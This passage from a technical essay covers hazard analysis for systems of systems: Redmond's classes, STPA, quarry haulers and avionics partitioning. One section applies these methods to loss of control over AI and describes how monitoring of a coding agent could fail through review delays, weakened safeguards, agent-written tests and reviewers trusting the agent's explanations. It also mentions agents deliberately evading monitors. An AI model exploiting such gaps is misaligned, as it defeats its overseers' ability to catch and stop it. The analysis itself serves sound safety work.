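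Redmond also argues that the search can usually stop at chains of five events, because longer ones are too improbable to matter. If the first failure has probability f and each later system passes it on with probability r, a chain with n such systems has probability f × rⁿ. With r at 0.5, four systems reduce the probability to about 6 percent of f. But a system that cannot detect an error will pass it on almost every time, and with r at 0.99, the probability after four systems is still about 96 percent of f. Redmond recognizes that his cutoff fails when systems pass on errors this consistently, but he is wrong to dismiss the case as practically improbable, because "subtle incorrect" errors are by definition the ones a system cannot detect.

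### Later work on a mine

Ali and Punnekkat of Mälardalen University in Sweden cite Redmond's three classes in *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation* (2023), but apply a different method to an underground mine. In the mine, driverless machines carry ore up a tunnel that human-driven vehicles also use. A traffic management system assigns the work, and a safety controller can order an emergency stop.

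Analysts first study each system with established techniques, such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. A software tool then links the results to show where a fault in one system affects another, where different faults have the same consequence, and where a safeguard in one system could counter a fault elsewhere. In one chain of events, out-of-date traffic management software fails, the driverless machines lose contact with it, and a collision follows.

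The tool extends Redmond's approach by tracing safeguards as well as faults, though Ali and Punnekkat do not sort the hazards they find into his classes. They call their results strong evidence that the tool works, but that overstates a demonstration on two scenarios with no other method for comparison. Including a safeguard in the graph can also make a system look safer than it is. The tool links the emergency stop to the collision hazard as a countermeasure, but they note that the safety controller cannot send the stop command to machines that have lost contact with the traffic management system, which is one of the situations that call for an emergency stop.

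Other researchers have relied more on simulation, as Bedau's definition would suggest. Ali and Punnekkat describe a technique by Alexander and colleagues that simulates many interacting systems, makes some of them behave abnormally and uses machine learning to trace the causes of the resulting accidents. So far its developers have tried it only on a small example.

### Classifying a hazard before it happens

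Redmond's classes work best as prompts for finding hazards in advance. An analyst can list every shared resource, handover and message in a design and ask how each could cause harm. Interoperability hazards are probably the hardest to find this way, because each team may think its own reading of a message is the obvious one.

A particular hazard can be hard to assign to one class. Baumgart and Punnekkat's quarry hauler, left without a controller by a mistaken message, fits two of Redmond's classes because an error crosses an interface while control is being transferred. Redmond's example of an interface hazard is also hard to classify. Two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after a radar aircraft told the pilots that the helicopters were unidentified. Redmond treats this as a misidentification that spread from the radar aircraft, but he also writes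 that its crew had correctly identified the helicopters as friendly. If the information was lost in communication, the accident looks more like an interoperability hazard. Only an investigation could settle which class fits, and by that point the classification is less useful.

Classifying emergence by Fromm's types requires knowing where the feedback is. Kopetz and colleagues warn about hidden channels, which are flows of information that the sender doesn't know about and the designers left out of their models. These often run through the physical surroundings, where one system changes something that another system's sensors pick up. A hidden channel can complete a feedback loop in a design that appears to have none.

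### Whether "emergent" means "not analyzed"

Rushby comes close to saying that engineers call a hazard emergent when they have not yet done the work of understanding it. He suspects that the idea of emergence is "more glitter than substance" and attributes every cause of emergent misbehavior to ignorance. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until someone adds a rule to the model that cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake. Once a theory explains the behavior, he no longer counts it as emergent. The history of deadlock supports him, and so do the losses of Ariane 5 and probably Mars Polar Lander, where the missing analysis was well within the engineers' abilities.

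Kopetz and colleagues call behavior emergent if explaining it requires concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation, so their definition does not depend on what anyone knows. Deadlock still qualifies, since a process running alone has no other process to wait for. An online note called *Emergent Properties* proposes a measurable test: a high-level description emerges from a low-level one if it is a function of the low-level one and allows more efficient prediction. The temperature and pressure of a simple gas pass this test, although physicists have long known how they arise from the motion of its atoms.

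These definitions make the word usable, but they don't refute Rushby's point about accidents, which concerns what engineers failed to foresee. He also concedes that emergent misbehavior may deserve to be treated as a separate kind of failure in sufficiently complicated systems. Engineers analyze simplified models, and for some systems no accurate description is simpler than the system itself. They may also overlook a requirement because it can't be defined for any single part. A car must not collide with anything, but a collision can't be defined for the brakes alone, so an engineer who checks the brakes against their own requirements won't come across that requirement.

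Both sides can therefore agree that some ignorance will remain. Rushby describes a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini to rate engineers' ignorance of each component as low, medium or high and work out how it adds up across a design. If the total gets too large, engineers would replace a poorly understood component with a simpler one they know better. The method should work fairly well for a purchased component whose inner workings are secret, but engineers cannot rate their ignorance of a requirement that nobody has thought of.

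## STPA: searching interactions for hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a design, including those that involve no broken part. Engineers use it to search systematically for safety requirements that nobody has thought of yet. Leveson developed the method, and its main reference is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018).

### Safety as a control problem

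STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller is meant to keep a process within safety constraints by sending it commands, called control actions, and getting feedback about the results. For example, if every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land in Chicago at 5 p.m., so air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which no single aircraft can guarantee.

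Every controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, a sensible command can be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. The software had a rule to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Nothing had broken, but apparently nobody knew about the rule. Mars Polar Lander's software probably also acted on a wrong picture, since it had recorded a touchdown while the lander was still in the air.

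### The four steps, applied to the company assistant

The hypothetical assistant described earlier published a customer's private records even though every component met its specification. STPA could have revealed this hazard before anyone used the assistant.

The analyst begins by defining losses and hazards. Here the loss is that outsiders obtain customers' private data, and the hazard is that text in or bound for the public forum contains such data. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get the system-wide constraint that text for the forum must never contain customers' private data.

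Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback returns. An administrator sets the assistant's permissions, the employee instructs the model, and the model sends commands to the database tool and the posting tool. As feedback, the database tool returns records, the posting tool confirms that a post is online, and the model reports to the employee. The diagram already shows two gaps: the employee sees no draft before publication, and records reach the model without any mark of who may read them.

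The analyst then takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four forms:

| Form | Example in the assistant |
|---|---|
| Not given | The employee does not order the removal of a post that contains private data. |
| Given wrongly | The model orders the publication of text that contains private data. |
| Wrong time or order | The model orders publication before the employee has checked the text. |
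| Wrong duration | The administrator leaves the assistant's access to a customer's record open after the billing question is settled, and the data gets into a later post. |

Whether an action is unsafe depends on the context. If the model fails to publish an ordinary question, the customer waits longer but no data leaks, so the analyst would leave that case out.

The last step is to find scenarios that would cause an unsafe action or make a correct one ineffective. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use four questions for this, which they take from Thomas. The assistant gives an example of each:

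- Could the controller act wrongly despite correct feedback? The model has the right record, but its instructions don't mention that the forum is public.
- Could the feedback be wrong, late or missing? The database tool returns private and public information together, with nothing to tell them apart.
- Could a correct command go unexecuted? The employee orders the removal of a post, but the posting tool has no function for removing one.
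- Could the process respond in an unexpected way? The tool removes the post, but the forum has already emailed it to subscribers.

Scenarios like these lead to more specific constraints. For example, once the assistant has retrieved a customer record, the posting tool must reject any text from that session until an employee has approved the exact wording. This rule concerns the database tool, the model and the posting tool together, so it would be missing from a specification written for any one of them. The employee's approval is also a new control action, so the analyst has to put it through the same steps. An employee who has approved a hundred harmless posts, for instance, might approve the next one without reading it.

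An analyst using STPA has far fewer cases to go through than a tester who tries every combination of tools. Fifty tools with three commands each give 150 control actions, and applying the four forms to each action gives 600 questions, compared with 230,300 possible sets of four tools. However, the questions are harder than the tests, because the analyst has to think of any context in which the action would be unsafe.

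### Methods that start from failures

Older methods focus on parts that fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. Fault trees start from the accident and work back to the failures that could cause it.

An FMEA of the assistant would list a database tool that returns the wrong record and a posting tool that garbles its text, but neither failure happened. A fault tree could contain the event "the model includes private data in a post", but an analyst looking for failures has little reason to think of it, because the model was following its instructions.

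Leveson and Thomas argue that these methods assume engineers can study the parts separately and then combine the results. This approach works if parts behave the same alone as together, there are no feedback loops, and engineers can examine interactions in pairs. It works for weight, because an object weighs as much as its pieces combined. Leveson and Thomas think it also worked well enough for older electromechanical systems, but works less well for systems that rely heavily on software.

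Studying components separately can also produce misleading probabilities. The maker of one aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Another system should have opened valves to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down that system's power unit. Suppose the smoke system fails once in a thousand uses. If the two failures were independent, a battery would vent with no way to clear the smoke once in 10 billion flight hours. If a venting battery always cuts the power, this would happen once in 10 million flight hours, a thousand times as often. An analyst can include the shared power supply in a fault tree, but only after noticing it.

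### What comparisons of the methods show

Leveson and Thomas claim that researchers have compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA and other established methods many times, and that in every case analysts using it found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson likewise calls the causes found with STPA a superset of those found with other techniques.

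The handbook gives no study designs or hazard counts alongside this claim and refers readers to workshop presentations, so its readers can't tell how large the advantage was or whether the analysts using each method had equal skill and time. Leveson and Thomas also have a stake in the result.

The most convincing of the reported evaluations used systems that had already had an accident the analysts did not know about. In some of these, only the analysts using STPA found the cause. This is a better test than counting hazards because the findings can be checked against a known cause, though a few accidents can't show how well a method works in general.

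Counts of hazards depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides them. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios for one system, found them too specific to work with, and grouped them into about 30. Someone comparing methods could report either number for the same analysis. A longer list may also contain more trivial entries. Even if one method finds 40 serious hazards and another finds the same 40 plus 20 more, both may miss a hazard that later causes a death.

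### Driverless haulers in a quarry

The quarry Baumgart and Punnekkat described is a Volvo Construction Equipment project in which eight driverless haulers carry crushed rock from a movable crusher to a stationary one. People drive the excavator and wheel loader that fill the haulers. The fleet can change during the day because an operator can take control of a hauler from the Fleet Control server to start it in the morning, remove it for repair or add it while the others are working.

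Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat tried STPA on the quarry in *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (2018) and reported "certain inadequacies". In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, they then examined the handover of one hauler in more detail. They listed two losses, injury to people and damage to equipment, and four hazards, such as a hauler entering a dangerous area. They checked the messages between the operator, Fleet Control and the hauler against the four forms of unsafe control action and found 15. A request for control that never arrives is harmless and a late one only frustrates the operator, but one sent by mistake is dangerous because Fleet Control may release the hauler to an operator who doesn't know about it.

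Baumgart and colleagues nevertheless concluded that plain STPA suits static, self-contained systems better than systems of systems. They objected that it examines control actions one at a time, which they thought made dangerous combinations impossible to find, and that its diagram omits each system's state. These states matter whenever a machine joins or leaves, because the hauler, the remote control and Fleet Control must all agree on who is in charge.

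They therefore added a simulation using Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which circles represent states and markers move between the circles when something happens. The researchers drew a net for each system, connected the nets and simulated the handover with different message delays. One simulation got stuck with markers in both of the hauler's states, autonomous and remote-controlled. A real hauler cannot be in both, but the researchers connected the result to a plausible sequence of events:

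1. The operator hands the hauler back to Fleet Control by mistake.
2. Fleet Control tells the hauler to switch to autonomous mode.
3. The operator immediately asks for control again.
4. Because messages take time to arrive, Fleet Control's record no longer matches the hauler's actual mode, and Fleet Control may send the hauler conflicting requests.
5. Depending on how the hauler handles these requests, it can end up in the wrong mode.

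Every message in this sequence is legitimate by itself. The researchers suggest designers could add extra states, including safe ones, and feedback for critical messages.

Baumgart and colleagues are right that the diagram omits states, but they go too far in saying that such combinations cannot be found with STPA. Wrong order is one of STPA's four forms of unsafe control action, and a server with an outdated record of a hauler's mode has a faulty process model, which an analyst should look for in the fourth step. The simulation's advantage is that it can produce a dangerous sequence nobody has thought of.

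Their simulation covered only one hauler with two modes, which is simpler than the real machine, and they found it difficult to show that the combined net was correct. Larger nets are also hard to build and maintain. If a hauler's mode and Fleet Control's record of it can each take two values, one hauler has four combinations and a fleet of eight has 4⁸, or 65,536.

*Controlling interactions with other systems*, by Javed, Muram and Punnekkat, describes SafeSoS, a process the quarry researchers developed later. Analysts first document the whole site, then the interactions between machines, and then each machine. They examine these descriptions using guide words, much as Redmond did. The guide word "more" can prompt them to ask what happens if the number of machines changes, so they may at least consider changing membership. *A Structured Safety Analysis Process for Systems-of-Systems (SafeSoS)*,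 by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, applies the process to an industrial transport system. It lists five methods, including fault trees and FMEA but not STPA, so the researchers evidently did not consider failure-based methods obsolete.

### Applications to AI

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied these methods to loss of control over AI, which roughly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple control loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI, and lists ways each part of the loop could contribute to a loss of control.

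Some of these concern the AI itself, such as goals that differ from the ones its designers intended. Others concern the people in charge, and tests of a model alone would miss them. A company may depend on a system so heavily that it is unwilling to switch it off, or may relax its safeguards after going without incidents only by luck.

Barrett and colleagues tried their list on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages, and found the list straightforward to apply. This is fairly weak evidence, because they wrote the list and chose the example. They also left out systems with several interacting AI agents, where emergent hazards seem especially likely.

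Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to study a coding agent that can change the code of the AI company that built it. They reconstructed a generic company of this kind from public documents, mainly by Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed that the company already had substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring and human review of code, and asked what could still go wrong.

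Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way to check a written plan for missing controllers, feedback and responsibilities. AI companies don't publish a single plan of this kind, so the researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, company reports and laws. They listed about 50 points where this plan was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents gave one named role the authority to expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but no named role had the authority to reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that someone inside a company may have this authority without the public knowing.

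The STPA control structure includes a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down the agent too late because the decision has to go through a slow procedure or the warning is waiting in a queue. OpenAI reported a 30-minute delay in reviewing its agents' activity. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time.

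The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for studying how ordinary variation in several activities can add up to a bad outcome, even if every control works as designed. The researchers modeled six activities, including writing code, reviewing it and setting policy, and described four patterns:

- Staff allow more and more exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once.
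- The company upgrades the model overnight, but its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent's code gradually fills the codebase, including the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up confirming the explanation when they should be judging the code independently.

Tests of the model alone would miss most of this, because the model would get the same scores whether its reviewers had ten changes to check each day or a thousand.

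Both studies are analyses on paper. Neither followed a real deployment to see whether the hazards occurred or whether the proposed constraints prevented harm, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed their findings in practice. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The researchers did discard some of their early patterns, including one that was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, which suggests that they were not just trying to make a long list.

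### The main criticisms

Two analysts can draw different control structures for the same system and so find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues concede this, but say that the methods at least let others audit the analysts' judgments. A missing arrow in a diagram is easier to point to than a gap in someone's private reasoning, but a reviewer still has to know that the arrow belongs there.

A company could also estimate how many hazards remain undiscovered by having two teams analyze the same system separately. If each team finds 30 hazards and 20 are on both lists, they have found 40 between them. A formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives an estimated total of 30 × 30 / 20, or 45, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, and both teams are likely to miss a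 subtle one.

Critics also object that STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas would reply that software and people do not fail at random, so a failure rate for them means little. That argument is persuasive for a fault like the one on Ariane 5, which was certain to occur on that trajectory. But it doesn't help an engineer who has found 15 unsafe control actions and has the money to deal with only five.

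Baumgart and colleagues point out that safety standards for machinery also require engineers to rate hazards. They describe an extension of STPA by Zhang and colleagues that uses reliability data to estimate how often losses would occur. This is useful for equipment with a long record, but most AI systems have no such record. Carlucci and colleagues decided against ranking their hazards because any numbers would have looked more precise than they were. Engineers without reliability data can still start with the most severe losses and the cheapest constraints.

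The last criticism is that nobody can prove an STPA analysis complete. Leveson and Thomas write that covering software and human operators means "ensuring that the hazard analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses", which is too strong. Barrett and colleagues more carefully say they know of no technique, including STPA, that can guarantee to identify every hazard. The four forms help an analyst to be thorough about control actions in the diagram, but not to find interactions that nobody drew, such as the hidden channels that Kopetz and colleagues warn about.

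### Who can draw the control structure

STPA requires someone who knows enough about all the parts to draw the whole system. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023) reports interviews with 14 automotive safety experts about what happens when a carmaker buys parts from suppliers. Twelve said carmakers and suppliers do not have full technical transparency, and eleven said a supplier has access only to information about its own part. Twelve also said suppliers do not receive the definition of the overall vehicle function, which they would need to identify hazards.

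Nouri and colleagues propose a variant called Sub-STPA, in which the carmaker analyzes the whole vehicle and gives each supplier safety requirements. The supplier then analyzes only its own part against those requirements. In their example of a camera system, the supplier has to model two elements instead of eight. Eleven of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for suppliers. However, they were judging a presentation, not the results of a real project, and all came from Swedish industry.

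Sub-STPA is a sensible way to divide the work, but it makes the carmaker responsible for finding every dangerous interaction between parts from different suppliers. A supplier that receives an incomplete requirement will carefully analyze its part against the wrong conditions, much as the makers of Ariane 5's inertial unit worked from a specification that omitted the rocket's new trajectory.

The carmaker also has to revisit the analysis whenever a part changes, because a new command or a slower message can make an old constraint inadequate. Somebody must have the authority to enforce the constraints. A company that runs a whole quarry can require every hauler to confirm its mode before moving. In a collaborative system of systems, an analyst might find the same hazard but have nobody who can order the change.

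## Integrated modular avionics: approval in increments

Aircraft manufacturers, like carmakers, buy parts from many suppliers and have to show that the parts are safe together. Since 2005 they have had a procedure for building this evidence one part at a time. It applies to integrated modular avionics (IMA), in which several aircraft functions share the same computers. The procedure comes from DO-297, a guidance document by the US standards body RTCA, and has six tasks. Four cover a first aircraft, and the other two cover changes and reuse.

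### From separate computers to shared ones

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot or flight management, an arrangement called a federated architecture. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) notes that, as a by-product, a fault in one system could not easily spread to other functions. But the duplicated equipment was expensive, and the functions interacted too little to do much together.

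An IMA platform consists of processors, memory, a network and an operating system. Suppliers write applications to run on it, and some could do much more harm than others. For example, one processor might run a fuel management application, a cockpit display and a maintenance log. A wrong fuel reading could endanger the aircraft, while a missing log entry would only inconvenience a mechanic.

Sharing a processor creates an emergent hazard, because a fault in the maintenance log can disturb the fuel application. The log could overwrite the fuel application's memory, fail to release the processor, or flood the network so that fuel readings arrive late. If nothing prevented this, engineers would have to develop the log as carefully as the fuel application, which would cancel much of the saving.

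Some problems remain even if the applications never disturb each other. *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, an undated draft circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that one platform failure can affect several functions at once and that identical modules may share a design error.

### How partitioning works

Partitioning means separating functions on shared equipment so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. The FAA calls partitioning robust if the separation holds in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors. The goal is to isolate functions as effectively as running them on separate computers would.

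Partitioning in space protects memory. The operating system gives each application its own range of addresses, and the hardware blocks any attempt to write outside it. Applications exchange data only through channels that the integrator sets up. Network switches can limit how much each sender transmits.

Partitioning in time protects access to the processor. ARINC 653, a standard for avionics operating systems, does this with a fixed schedule that repeats for as long as the computer is on. The example processor might repeat this one every 100 milliseconds:

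| Milliseconds | Application running |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Fuel management |
| 20–50 | Cockpit display |
| 50–90 | Maintenance log |
| 90–100 | None |

If the maintenance log gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system takes the processor away at 90 milliseconds, and the fuel application starts on time at 100. The fuel supplier can also calculate the longest possible delay without knowing anything about the other applications. A sensor reading that just misses one window waits at most 100 milliseconds for the next, and the application then has 20 milliseconds to process it, so the delay never exceeds 120 milliseconds. The drawback is that a fixed schedule leaves the processor idle whenever an application finishes early.

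All this depends on the tables that define the schedule and the memory ranges. If a wrong entry gives two applications the same memory, the operating system will enforce that mistake. In its draft, the FAA therefore wants engineers to treat these tables as carefully as the software that uses them. If a tool generates the tables and nobody would otherwise notice its errors, engineers must also show that the tool is trustworthy.

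Partitioning resembles the computer security problem of keeping two users of one machine from affecting each other. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* uses mathematical techniques from that field to define what it means for applications on a shared computer not to interfere with each other.

### What partitioning has to guarantee

In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) asked whether regulators could approve parts separately and then combine the approvals. He wrote the paper before DO-297 existed, hoping to help the committees working on the question.

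His answer, in the most general form, was no, and his example was Concorde's tires. Engineers who study a tire consider its normal connections with the aircraft, such as the weight it carries and the heat it gives off after takeoff. But a disintegrating tire can pierce a fuel tank in the wing. No description of the normal interface includes this hazard, and a different aircraft might not have it. Engineers have to examine the tires on the aircraft that will use them to find it.

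Rushby then narrowed the question to programs for the same aircraft. Engineers can't sensibly approve control software apart from the thing it controls, but they might examine two such programs separately. His example was an engine controller and the software for a thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Engineers examine each program using assumptions about the other, then check that each program does what the other assumes.

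This reasoning is circular and can be unsound. If each program is guaranteed to work correctly only as long as the other does, both can fail without violating either guarantee. Logicians have rules that avoid this problem, and Rushby cited one by McMillan that he thought suitable.

A harder problem is that regulators care most about what happens when something breaks. The assumptions must therefore cover how the engine controller behaves after it has failed. Rushby proposed ranking each program's promises by level, with normal service at level 0 and worse service at higher numbers. Engineers would then have to show this for every program and every level *i*:

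A program delivers level *i* or better if its own faults are no worse than level *i* and every program it interacts with delivers level *i* or better.

Suppose the engine controller drops to level 1 and stops sending the engine's speed. The reverser may drop to level 1 too, perhaps by using a safe default value. But the reverser's reduced service must not push the engine controller down to level 2, or each could keep degrading the other in steps, which Rushby called the domino effect.

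Partitioning is needed because these promises cover only the data that programs exchange. They do not prevent a failed engine controller from overwriting the reverser's memory or taking its processor time. Something outside both programs has to do that, since a failed program cannot be relied on to stay within its own memory and processor time. If partitioning works, a faulty program can harm others only by sending them bad data or by doing its own job badly, and engineers can plan for both.

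In the slides *Compositional Certification*, Rushby stated the requirement more strictly, saying there must be no path between components except the known interfaces, even if a component is faulty or malicious. In another set, *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby listed paths that engineers may overlook, including shared resources and the equipment under control. For example, an engine controller and a thrust reverser affect each other through the motion of the aircraft. Partitioning their memory does not prevent this kind of interaction, so engineers have to look for it when they study the whole aircraft.

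Rushby's approach also works only if programs do not depend on each other too heavily. For example, if the engine controller waits for the reverser to confirm each message as a precaution, it could wait forever if the reverser crashes. Rushby, following Kopetz, preferred a design in which the sender continues without waiting for confirmation and the receiver handles missing data.

### Who answers for what

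DO-297 divides the work among several parties, although one company may fill more than one role:

- The platform supplier shows that the shared hardware and operating system work, including the partitioning, and tells users what conditions they must respect.
- The application supplier shows that its software does its job, states how much processor time, memory and network capacity it needs, and shows that it respects the platform's conditions.
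- The integrator divides up the platform's resources, configures it, and checks the complete set of applications.
- The applicant, usually the aircraft manufacturer, asks for approval of the aircraft and is responsible for every part of it, including parts with evidence that a regulator accepted earlier.
- The authority, such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reviews the evidence and decides how much credit to give.

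The platform's conditions make up its usage domain, which the FAA's draft defines as an "exhaustive list". If users meet all of these conditions, the supplier guarantees that the platform will perform as documented. The Ariane 5 inquiry board wanted this kind of declared limit.

### One application through the six tasks

The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) explains how US applicants can use the six tasks. It is an advisory circular, so applicants may propose another method. The hypothetical fuel management application shows how evidence accumulates.

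In **Task 1, module acceptance**, the platform supplier shows that its processor module and operating system meet their requirements. The authority's acceptance counts toward later approval but is not permission to fly. The partitioning evidence and the usage domain carry forward to later tasks, but there is no evidence about fuel yet.

**Task 2** is to accept the application. The fuel supplier tests its software on the module and finds that the software needs at most 14 of its 20 milliseconds. The supplier can rely on the evidence from Task 1 that other applications won't disturb the software, but still has to show that it calculates fuel correctly and stays within the usage domain.

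**Task 3 is to accept the assembled system.** The integrator loads all three applications and checks that together they stay within the platform's limits. They use 90 of the 100 milliseconds. A fourth application that needed 15 would not fit, even if it had passed all its own tests. The integrator must also show that it has configured the platform correctly and that the applications exchange data as intended.

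How much testing the complete set of applications needs is open to interpretation. One passage in DO-297 can be read as requiring integrators to test with every application loaded. The FAA's draft allows them to integrate and verify applications independently if the platform's partitioning justifies it. This saves more work than any other part of the procedure, but a flaw in the partitioning could then invalidate the evidence for every application.

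**Task 4** integrates the system on the aircraft, where the fuel application works with real tanks, sensors, wiring and pilots. Earlier evidence still counts, but some of it can't replace tests of the whole system. For functions essential to safe flight, for instance, the FAA wants lightning tests on the integrated system with the wiring and software the aircraft will use.

The FAA accepts a later task only after the applicant has completed the earlier ones it depends on. After certifying the aircraft, the FAA can issue a letter recording its acceptance of the fuel application. The letter is optional and mainly useful for reusing the application. The letter and its attachments list the exact version, the supplier's assumptions, the usage domain and the work left for integrators.

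Task 5 is managing a change. Any change to the application invalidates its letter. Suppose the supplier corrects an error, and the new version still fits in 20 milliseconds and sends the same messages. The supplier retests the fuel application and the integrator reintegrates it, but the evidence about the display and the log still stands. DO-297 calls a system composable if adding an application does not invalidate what engineers have already verified about the others.

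If the new version needs 25 milliseconds, the schedule still has room, but the display and the log start five milliseconds later. The integrator then has to check whether anything depended on the old timing.

Changes also create a record-keeping problem. Ten components with three versions each can form 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations, and the manufacturer may have approval for only a few. The FAA strongly recommends that the aircraft's computers check which versions are installed and prevent departure if the combination is invalid.

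In **Task 6**, a second manufacturer reuses the fuel application on another aircraft. The FAA will normally not review the original evidence again if the software is unchanged, runs on the same hardware, does the same job and stays within the letter's limits. The second manufacturer still has to complete Tasks 3 and 4, because the FAA does not allow reuse of evidence about an assembled system or its installation.

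The FAA interprets "same hardware" strictly. A newer processor from the same family does not qualify automatically, and the manufacturer would have to show again that the software meets all its objectives. Earlier environmental tests may not apply either, since a helicopter vibrates differently from an airplane. If the new aircraft's tanks had a different shape, the fuel application might no longer perform the same function.

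The FAA can cancel a letter after an accident, or if it learns that the application's requirements were incomplete. Cancellation stops further reuse but does not ground aircraft that already have the application. The FAA would issue a separate order, called an airworthiness directive, for those aircraft.

The FAA says that reuse saves work "without compromising system safety". This is reasonable to expect if everyone meets the conditions, but the circular describes a procedure and does not measure how well it has worked.

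### Processors with several cores

ARINC 653 schedules work best on a processor with a single core, which runs one application at a time. Even there, data that one application leaves in the cache, a small fast memory, can slow down the next. A multicore processor makes the problem much worse because it runs several applications simultaneously. Even if they have separate cores and memory ranges, they can still compete for the same cache and for the bus that connects the cores to main memory.

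Suppose the fuel application's 14 milliseconds consist of 8 for calculation and 6 for waiting on memory. An application on another core then starts copying large amounts of data, and each memory access takes three times as long. The fuel application now needs 8 + 18 = 26 milliseconds and misses its 20-millisecond window. The other application has not broken any rule about memory or scheduling. The fuel supplier could not have found this problem by testing its software in isolation.

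The Certification Authorities Software Team, an informal group of aviation regulators, addressed interference between software running on different processor cores in a 2016 position paper, CAST-32A. EASA turned the approach into official guidance as AMC 20-193 in 2022, and the FAA followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. Applicants have to identify how this interference can occur, then prevent it or show that its effects are acceptable.

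An applicant that can show robust partitioning on the multicore platform may still verify applications separately. Otherwise, engineers have to measure each application's timing with the other software running as it will on the aircraft. This loses much of the benefit of incremental approval, because a change to one application can affect the timing of all the others.

Designers can limit each core's memory traffic, divide the cache, or leave other cores idle while a critical application runs. These measures give up some of the speed that made a multicore processor attractive. Proving that no interference remains is also difficult, because chip makers often keep details of the internal connections secret and the slowest run in a test may not be the slowest possible.

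### The A350's 149-hour limit

In 2017, EASA acted on reports that some avionics on Airbus A350s had lost communication with the aircraft's network. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Periodic Reset of A350 Internal Clock* quotes the agency on the consequences, which ranged from lost redundancy to the complete loss of a function on shared equipment.

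EASA (2017) ordered operators to switch the aircraft's power off and on while on the ground, first within 30 days and then at least once every 149 hours of continuous power, to reset an internal timer. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017) followed in September. The timer may have been a counter that overflowed, since 149 hours is within eight minutes of 2²⁹ milliseconds, but this is a guess based only on the number.

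Partitioning protects applications from each other, but it is not designed to stop such a fault in the platform they all depend on. Duplicate equipment may not help much either, since identical units switched on at the same time will reach 149 hours together, much as Ariane 5's two inertial units shut down together.

The order effectively added a new condition to the platform's usage domain after approval. Every application could have passed Tasks 2 and 3 without anyone discovering the fault behind it, because the fault takes six days to appear and a test lasting a few hours or a few days would miss it.

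EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2019), which revised the order, exempted A350s that Airbus had built with two modifications. A second EASA order for Airbus aircraft set the same 149-hour limit, and operators could end the restarts by updating the software on the shared computing modules. The identical limit suggests that both groups of aircraft shared a platform component. If so, reusing it had spread a fault along with the evidence. But regulators and Airbus knew which aircraft were affected and could reach every operator.

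### Guidance in 2026

The FAA's draft would replace the 2013 circular, which was still on the agency's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* list when it last updated that page in May 2024. By late 2026 the draft was not on the FAA's list of *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, but this doesn't establish whether the agency had adopted it. The corresponding European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)*, dates from 2018.

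Regulators have moved toward approving more before anyone chooses an aircraft. Under the 2013 circular, the FAA issues acceptance letters only as part of a particular aircraft or engine program. EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2017) proposed authorizing functions on already authorized platforms, independently of any aircraft. The FAA's draft includes similar authorizations, but warns that they do not show that a part suits a particular aircraft. An "open" authorization lets an applicant add applications later if the applicant shows that they do not impair partitioning or resource allocation.

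In its draft, the FAA also calls DO-297's treatment of cybersecurity inadequate and tells applicants to use newer standards. This matters for partitioning because an attacker will look for the paths that engineers overlooked.

### Conditions for incremental approval

Regulators can give credit for one part at a time only if several conditions hold:

- Something outside the applications enforces the partitioning, and it keeps working when an application fails.
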